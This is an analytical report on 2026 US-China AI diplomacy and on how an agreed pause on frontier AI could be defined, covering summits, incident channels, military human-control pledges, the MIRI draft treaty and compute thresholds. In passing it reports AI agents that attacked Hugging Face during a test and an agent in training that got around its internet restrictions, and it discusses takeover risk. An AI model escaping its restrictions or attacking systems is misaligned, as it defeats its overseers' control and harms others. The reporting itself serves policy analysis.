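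Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems better suited to accidents. A government that has launched an attack will not announce it, and one that has suffered an attack may not want the suspected attacker to learn how much it knows. Reporting an accident could still give away sensitive information, because a laboratory cannot easily explain what its system did without revealing something about what the system can do. Triolo said that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected such information.

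The Washington results do slightly better on the four tests than anything from Beijing. The two governments issued separate texts with no sign that either meant to create legal duties, so the commitments are political. The promise to hold another round by November is specific enough for an outsider to check, but the promise to set up a channel has no deadline. Each side can easily see whether a meeting takes place, but has no reliable way to learn of an incident the other has kept quiet. Neither text sets a penalty for a missed meeting or a withheld warning.

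### Whether the dialogue met in November

On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech by Bessent to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. Bessent said the two countries had begun by establishing the dialogue. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said they were setting up the direct channel for incidents. The channel was therefore still unfinished more than six weeks after the summit, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it is operating.

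The testing exchange could be useful because each country would learn how the other tests models for dangerous abilities. But Bessent did not say what should happen if a model failed a test, so each country could compare methods and still release whatever it wanted.

There seems to be no public report that the dialogue held its November round. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) covers a different event with a similar name, a meeting on November 12 between the Communist Party's International Department and visitors from American political parties, business and policy circles. They discussed the relationship in general, and the report doesn't mention AI. Xinhua called the meeting "candid, in-depth and constructive", the same three adjectives it had used for the AI talks in September, so the description is weak evidence of how either meeting went.

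The silence is fairly good evidence that no full round took place before the end of the Shenzhen summit. Chinese state media had reported the September talks within a day or two, and China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on November 13, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials had good reason to publicise an AI round in the same way just before the presidents met. They could still have met quietly or later in the month, and Bessent, who was in Shenzhen, may have discussed AI with his counterparts there. If no round took place by the end of November, the two governments failed to keep the only dated promise on AI that they had made all year.

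### Shenzhen: humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met on November 19 alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This was potentially the most important AI result of the year, but it rests on his word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the White House had still not issued a readout by November 20.

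In one interview, quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The three versions differ in what they allow. If a general orders an attack and sends in drones that choose their own targets, the third version allows it because a human launched the operation. The first would require a person to take part in each choice of target. Whether the second allows it depends on whether a single drone strike is a major action.

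The word "involved" is also as vague as "human control" was in the 2024 Lima statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries. The United States is moving in a similar direction. On September 30, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Both militaries could continue these efforts under the mildest of Bessent's three versions.

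The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit does not include a military pledge like the one Bessent described. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reported that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI and drug controls and planned to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Beijing may well accept some version of what Bessent described, since it agreed at Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima promise in their readouts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

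Even if the presidents made the promise as Bessent described it, it fails the four tests. Nobody has suggested that either president meant it to create legal duties. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, and that they still had to settle which operations count as major. Even with a definition, compliance would be hard to check because the evidence would be inside secret command systems. No one has mentioned a penalty. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June that were partly about preserving human judgement in the US military, but Congress has not passed them, so they do not yet support the promise in American law.

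Bessent distinguished the understanding from any limit on development. When a CNBC interviewer asked how the United States could agree to restrict military AI and still win the race, he replied that these were "two very different" matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." The understanding governs how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to build more capable systems.

### "Joint guardrails"

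Trump went further than Bessent at a White House press conference on November 20. Referring to the name "super intelligence", he said the trouble with AI was that "it may be too super", and added, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

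KJZZ called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies. Trump had already used the word on the way home from Beijing in May, but the commitment was now firmer. In May the two leaders had talked about "possibly" working together, and now Trump said they had agreed to do it. He also told Fox News that week that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

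In Shenzhen, however, Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presented the two presidents as having opposite views on governing AI. Trump's statements can be reconciled, because he was rejecting rules made by many countries and offering a deal between two, which he described as something for "the two of us". Chinese officials had argued in Geneva that the United Nations should be the main place for governing AI, but Xi's call for coordination with Washington suggests that Beijing will also accept a deal between the two countries, at least on safety.

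Trump's domestic position may explain the timing. His party had just lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, voters in both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Promising guardrails let him respond to some of that pressure without having to give anything up yet. At the same press conference he also said, "whoever wins SI wins", so he is unlikely to have meant anything that would slow American developers down.

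The joint guardrails are so far only an intention to reach some agreement. They impose no obligations, so there is nothing to verify or penalize. The Chinese readout records a general wish to cooperate on AI safety, which is consistent with Trump's announcement but doesn't confirm it.

### Plans for Miami

The two presidents' fourth meeting of 2026 is due in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his Doral golf resort in Miami. Their meeting may be the main event. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and that sources saw the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting.

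The known business of the Miami meeting is trade. Tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction are unfinished, and the tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027. Both matters appear to be left for that meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of late November, neither government seems to have published an AI agenda for it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer something easy that showed results. If he is right, the meeting is likely to produce at most a working incident channel, a written version of the military understanding or a first list of guardrails on AI. Any of these would be real progress, but none would require either country to train fewer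 or smaller models.

### No proposal for a pause

No public source shows either government proposing a pause or an agreed slowdown at any of the three summits or in the talks between summits. The American government proposed exchanging testing methods and creating a way to report incidents. Xi proposed coordination on safety risks and human control.

Xi may have proposed a pause privately, but this is not very likely. Chinese readouts routinely report what Xi has urged an American president to do, and an offer to pause would have made China look like the more responsible of the two powers. Trump would probably have wanted to announce that he had turned it down. He did complain in September that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", but he did not make clear who "they" were and may have meant critics at home. If he meant China, the remark fits badly with his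 claim a few days earlier that Beijing also wanted to leave AI where it was.

Xi's phrase about human control comes closest to the idea of a pause. Read strictly, a promise to keep AI under human control would require a country to halt development once control was in doubt. Some people in the industry think that point is coming. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. But neither Xi nor his government has publicly said that development should stop at some level. Without a stated limit, any developer can say that its next model is under control and carry on.

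Outside the summits, politicians have proposed a pause. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. She was speaking only for herself, and her demand concerned American law. Neither president has adopted it or proposed a version of it to the other.

| Date and place | US text | Chinese text | Legal form | Duty to act | Pause or slowdown |
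|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13–15, 2026, Beijing | No mention of AI in the fact sheet; officials spoke of guardrails and of talks on non-state actors | No official text recording an AI accord has come to light | Unwritten promise to talk, by American accounts | Hold talks, with no date set | None reported |
| September 23–25, 2026, Washington | "SI" dialogue on risks and benefits, next round by November; channel for "SI incidents" | AI dialogue on risks and benefits, next round in November; channel for AI incidents | Political commitment in separate texts | Hold the next round; set up the channel, with no deadline | No mention; Trump told reporters there would be no "brakes" |
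| November 19, 2026, Shenzhen | No readout by November 20; Bessent described an agreement on humans in military decisions, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI; Xi urged both sides to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control | Spoken American claims; general promise of cooperation in the Chinese readout | Keep humans involved in major military actions, without a definition and by the American account only | None reported |

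## What an agreed pause would have to define

Neither president has proposed a pause, so no official text defines one. Researchers, company heads and campaigners have published proposals of their own, and people use "pause" and similar words for at least five different measures:

- A halt to training above a compute threshold. Developers may not start a training run that would use more than a set number of FLOP. They can keep running the models they already have and train smaller ones.
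- A ban on building superintelligence. This forbids a result but leaves open how close to it a developer may go.
- A slowdown. Work continues, but developers wait longer or test more between one model and the next.
- A halt triggered by a stated danger sign. Nothing stops on the day governments sign. Training stops later, if a model shows an ability or behaviour that the agreement names, such as copying itself to outside computers.
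- A halt to automated AI research. Developers stop using AI systems to design and train their successors, while human researchers carry on.

A company could obey one of these rules while breaking another. A laboratory that cancelled its next large training run but set thousands of copies of its current model to work on better training methods would comply with a compute threshold and violate a halt to automated research. A rival that trained a far larger model using only human researchers would comply with the halt but exceed the threshold. If Trump and Xi announced "a pause" without choosing among these measures, their officials would still have most of the negotiating to do.

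### What the main public calls ask for

The best-known early call for a pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories carried on training. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", so a developer could not have known in advance whether a planned training run was allowed. A limit set at GPT-4's level would also by now forbid ordinary commercial models.

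The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once most scientists agree that it can be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the early signatories. The statement sets no fixed term or compute limit. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or when ordinary work on a better model becomes "development of superintelligence".

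In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, AI company employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development, which it could do without delaying any model. They also argued that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they had not called for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and likewise read the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination, with no change of pace now.

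In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. China would therefore be involved only at the third step. The US and Chinese governments both rejected the essay, according to Alberto in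 *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Executives who endorsed a slowdown did not all mean the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei's call. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. A company that holds back a finished model may protect the public from misuse, but it can still use the model internally to build the next one.

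Amodei gave more detail on November 30. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he did not propose values for those thresholds. The plan combines a slowdown, a halt triggered by danger signs, and a temporary limit on automated research.

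In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason counts against an American pause, but much less against one that China joins.

The blogger thezvi pressed Amodei, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply to a joint pause, so he may well oppose that too.

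Other critics want a ban. Representative Greg Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The signatories of the 2025 statement, by contrast, would lift their ban once its two conditions were met.

### The most detailed draft treaty

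The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, has gone furthest in turning a halt into treaty language. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

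| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10²² FLOP and the bans above | Developers report the code and data beforehand, use only listed techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

These limits would keep new training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the draft's main limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the line low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

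Each government would have to obey the limits itself and enforce them on everyone in its jurisdiction. It would also have to declare all but small clusters of AI chips, and ban research, whether by people or AI systems, that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. The research ban would extend to better AI chips, with exceptions for specific applications such as medical diagnosis. If monitoring of a permitted run revealed worrying abilities, the coalition's technical body could order the developer to pause. The draft therefore combines a compute threshold, a ban on superintelligence and a halt triggered by danger signs.

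Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft agreement does not exist and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The draft is therefore a poor opening offer to Trump, who treats that lead as the main thing to protect. It is more useful as a list of the issues negotiators would have to settle.

### Who stops, for how long, and what ends it

The 2023 letter addressed laboratories, and Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. A treaty binds governments, which then have to control companies, universities and their own armed forces. The draft makes no general exemption for armed forces, but allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites. A complete military exemption could undermine the agreement, because a company could carry out a forbidden training run under a defence contract. Yet the US and Chinese armed forces both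 want AI, so their governments may well ask for such an exemption.

Open-weight developers publish the numbers inside a model so that anyone can download and modify it, and governments cannot recall the copies. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using published models, and the 10²³ limit is meant only to stop large modifications. Negotiators would also need a rule on publication. If an agreement stopped only training, a company could still publish a powerful model it had finished just before the pause began, and developers in countries outside the agreement could build on it.

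Those other countries matter even if the United States and China both comply. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. These rough estimates suggest that a pause between only two countries could work only if it were short.

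The proposed pauses range from months to decades. Signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted at least six months. Amodei's wait would last two or three months for each much more capable model, while Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Their conditions also include agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Judging whether these conditions are met would be partly subjective, so it matters who decides. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to any positive decision of the governing council,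 so either could keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. If the pause instead expired unless both renewed it, either could end it by refusing to renew. Because a country might leave, the draft also lets the council cap chip production so that nobody can build up a stockpile for a quick restart.

### Hard cases for the definition

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on existing models. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. A ban on only the initial training of new models would not cover this work. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, and applies the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP to any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

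Even so, its limits apply to each run. Unless negotiators added a rule for counting runs together, a developer could try to split a large job into many runs just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval. Negotiators would also have to decide how to count the computing that produces the attempts. Otherwise, a developer could generate millions of attempts, call that ordinary use of the model, and report only the final adjustment as training.

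Extra compute used to run a finished model is harder for a pause to cover. A developer can often get better answers by letting the model work longer on a problem or by running many copies together. Neither these methods nor better instructions change the model's internal numbers, so the draft does not count them as training. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should therefore halt training before anyone produces a model that could cause a catastrophe when run. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control use, which would require more invasive measures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test at the time, and a halt to training the day before would not have stopped them.

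OpenAI's pauses after that attack show why the wording of an agreement would matter. On August 18 the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*. These pauses covered only certain kinds of training at one company. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, but were also said to be working on new, more powerful models.

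Later in September OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted its promise to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and "with tool-use" could apply only to inference or to all three activities. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could keep training its best models as long as they did not use tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press described it as a pause in training the latest models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition it could judge for itself. In a US-China agreement, each government would need to know what the other meant by "tool-use" and who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

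Anthropic has tried something closer to a slowdown. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei said this was not a response to any incident. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model's output to improve the abilities of later ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Neither measure limits the size of the next training run, so Anthropic could still make up some of the lost time by training on more chips.

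### How a fixed threshold loses force

Negotiators can write a compute threshold as a number, and a developer can estimate before training whether a run will exceed it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing.

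Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the two governments ban runs of that size or larger. After a year, a developer could get the same result with about 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, which the ban allows. After two years, it would take about 1.1×10²⁵, a ninth of the original amount. A run just under the limit would by then match one that needed about 9×10²⁶ FLOP when the governments signed.

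A lower limit stays effective for longer, but not indefinitely. The table shows how soon a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if the compute it needs falls at each of three steady rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years |
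| 4 times | 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 years |

Newer estimates do not settle which row is right. In January 2025 Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the gain was about four times a year. Later that year, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the gain since 2012 depended on the scale of training, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, a single yearly rate is misleading, and a very low threshold may stay effective for longer than one near the frontier. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress.

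The draft's research ban is meant to slow these gains, though it would be hard to enforce on small teams. The draft also lets the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. After 30 days, the United States and China would both have to approve the change, so an objection from either would restore the old thresholds.

Amodei's capability thresholds would avoid this problem, because the pause would cover any model that passed a test for a dangerous ability, however little computing went into it. But the two governments would have to agree on the tests and trust each other's results, including results for models that a company and its government wanted to keep secret. Trump has already ruled out sharing much in the AI dialogue, so he would probably resist such testing at least as strongly as a limit on compute.

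## Why both governments have declined to slow down

The US and Chinese governments gave their clearest official answers to the idea of slowing down in September 2026, when they responded to Amodei's essay. Trump dismissed the idea because he thinks the United States is winning and wants it to stay ahead. Beijing objected mainly to the parts of Amodei's plan that would hold China back. Trump's reasoning would rule out almost any slowdown, but it is unclear from Beijing's objection how it would respond to an even-handed one.

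### Washington's conditions

The Trump administration set out its policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Most of the recommendations follow from that claim: fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. The White House also wanted the government to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with building weapons, but these tests don't require anyone to slow down.

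Trump has made the same case more bluntly. In August 2026 he claimed that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that he said "whoever wins AI, wins" the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He then called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Speaking by phone to a conference that month, he said critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to happen, and added, "that could also be China" (quoted more fully in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). KSL's *Trump says working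 with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that on September 29, days after agreeing to an AI dialogue with Xi, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology because it would hurt American companies.

Trump's tone changed after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in an interview broadcast on November 8, but he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to bdnews24's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that some industry leaders see a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people claimed, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. On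 November 19 he told Fox News that he and Xi would "work together on reasonable regulations", Frudd reported.

News outlets disagree about a word in the speech against AI regulation that Trump gave in Shenzhen the same day. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and VOA reported the word as "globalist". "Robust" would rule out strong domestic rules as well as international ones, while "globalist" would rule out only international ones. "Globalist" is more consistent with his Fox interview, and he uses the word often. Either way, his position has shifted since September, when he didn't want to govern AI with Xi at all. But he has made every offer on the condition that the United States keep its lead, and a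 pause is the measure least likely to meet that condition.

Bessent has given a security reason for the same condition. He told CNBC in November that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". His claim about the source of attacks is wrong as he put it, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI models, though he may have meant deliberate attacks by criminals or foreign governments. His argument about defence is harder to dismiss. If hackers can use strong models to find flaws in software, defenders need models at least as strong to find and repair the flaws first, and a pause would limit them to the models they had when it began.

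### Beijing's conditions

China's main statement of principle is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test and assess risks. It also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes the use of technological monopolies or exclusive groups to obstruct them. In July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that paired safety rules with more computing infrastructure and wider use of AI across the economy. Beijing therefore treats development and control as parts of one policy, and neither text proposes a halt.

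At a regional summit in South Korea in November 2025, after Trump had left, Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would set governance rules and treat AI as a public good. Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai, and by June 2026 Beijing was stepping up preparations, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. China would have far more influence in such a body than in an arrangement among American companies and their allies.

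Beijing has also been willing to deal with Washington one-on-one. On May 19, 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch government talks on AI, and said the two "major AI powers" needed to work together on its development and governance, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted what Xi said about human control at the White House in September as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. Shakil, Martinez and Rozen's *Trump* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington used the same phrase in November when it responded to Trump's Fox interview.

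In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times went further in an editorial, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

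In the passages KPBS quoted, Guo and the editorial attacked the terms and did not argue that AI should develop as fast as possible. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, told reporters that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if Washington wants it while denying China frontier compute. A proposal that left out the chip controls would show whether Beijing's real objection is to containment. Until somebody makes one, Chinese officials can endorse human control of AI without having to say what they would give up for it.

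### What the leader gains

Trump's slogan rests on three premises: leading in AI brings lasting power, a pause would give up the lead, and the rival would not stop anyway.

The first premise is more plausible for AI than for most technologies, because AI can help build better AI. If a laboratory's models do much of its research, a small lead could grow by itself. A country with such a lead might also gain a decisive advantage in hacking and military planning before its rival could respond.

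Leads in AI have so far been hard to keep. Rivals can learn from published research, hire the same people and copy the behaviour of finished models. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many companies use the technique. The American complaint implies that being first gives a developer only a temporary advantage.

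A supporter of the race can answer that a temporary lead may be enough. If automated research soon takes off, the country that gets there a few months early might never have to worry about being copied again. Nobody can rule out that forecast, but rapid progress would also increase the danger of losing control, because the faster a system improves, the less time its developers have to find out whether they can control it. Amodei himself predicted that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months unless developers slow down. The first country to build such a system would win the race only if the system still followed instructions. Trump denies that this danger is serious, so his argument for racing also depends on his being right about that.

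### How large the lead is

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead in AI by at least a year, and that some people say two, CBS News reported. He did not say how he measured the lead. Bessent was vaguer in May, when he said the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced AI industry".

Researchers who test models usually find a smaller gap. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines the results of many tests into one score and counts how long Chinese developers take to match each American record. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cited estimates of four to eight months. Those estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries,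 although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind".

The gap looks smallest on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top American model there led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent, according to Stanford University figures that Fudan University cites. That percentage cannot be converted into a lead in months. Voters may also see little difference between two chatbots that differ greatly in their ability to do research or break into a network.

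All of these measures depend on models that outsiders can use, so they miss any that American companies have built but not yet released. This could explain some of the difference between Trump's figure and the others. The American lead may also have grown since the winter. Still, the published evidence supports a lead of several months better than one of a year and a half.

### What a pause would do to a lead

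Whether a joint pause would cost the United States that lead depends on how negotiators write it.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers are nine months behind American ones, and the two governments agree that for one year neither country will train a model more capable than today's best American one. At their present pace, Chinese developers would reach that limit in nine months, so the American lead in models would be gone when the limit expired. If developers in both countries instead stopped training for the year, China's best model would still be nine months behind when training resumed.

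The United States would lose its lead under the ceiling, while China would have to accept second place for a year under a full halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is closer to a halt because it sets a low limit on new training. It would leave China with weaker models, and China would probably see this as the containment its officials complain about. American officials might still object, because they could not be sure that China would stay nine months behind. Chinese developers could narrow the gap during the year by designing better chips or stealing model files.

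Each government's willingness to pause also depends on how it expects the competition to go. A leader that expects to be overtaken should welcome a pause, while a follower that expects to overtake should refuse one. In 2026 both governments seem to expect to do well. Trump thinks the American lead is safe if nobody interferes with it, and McGuire observed after the September summit that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

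### Whether Beijing would stop

Trump told CBS in November, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." He also claimed that China has no guardrails on AI. That is untrue of AI products, since Chinese rules have required companies since 2023 to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules mainly control what a model may say and how a company runs it. They do not cap training, so Trump has a point if he meant limits on how capable a model may become.

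Commentators disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence, but some Chinese executives clearly want to. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described general human-level AI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that the final aim was artificial superintelligence. The American complaints about distillation, if accurate, also suggest that Chinese developers are trying hard to match the most advanced models.

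The Chinese government's plans put more weight on the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI Plus programme, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Researchers at Fudan University argue that Washington is becoming less concerned about a Chinese OpenAI than about China being first to spread AI through industry and society, helped by cheap models that anyone can download. Private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States than in China, which is consistent with only the United States focusing entirely on developing the most advanced models.

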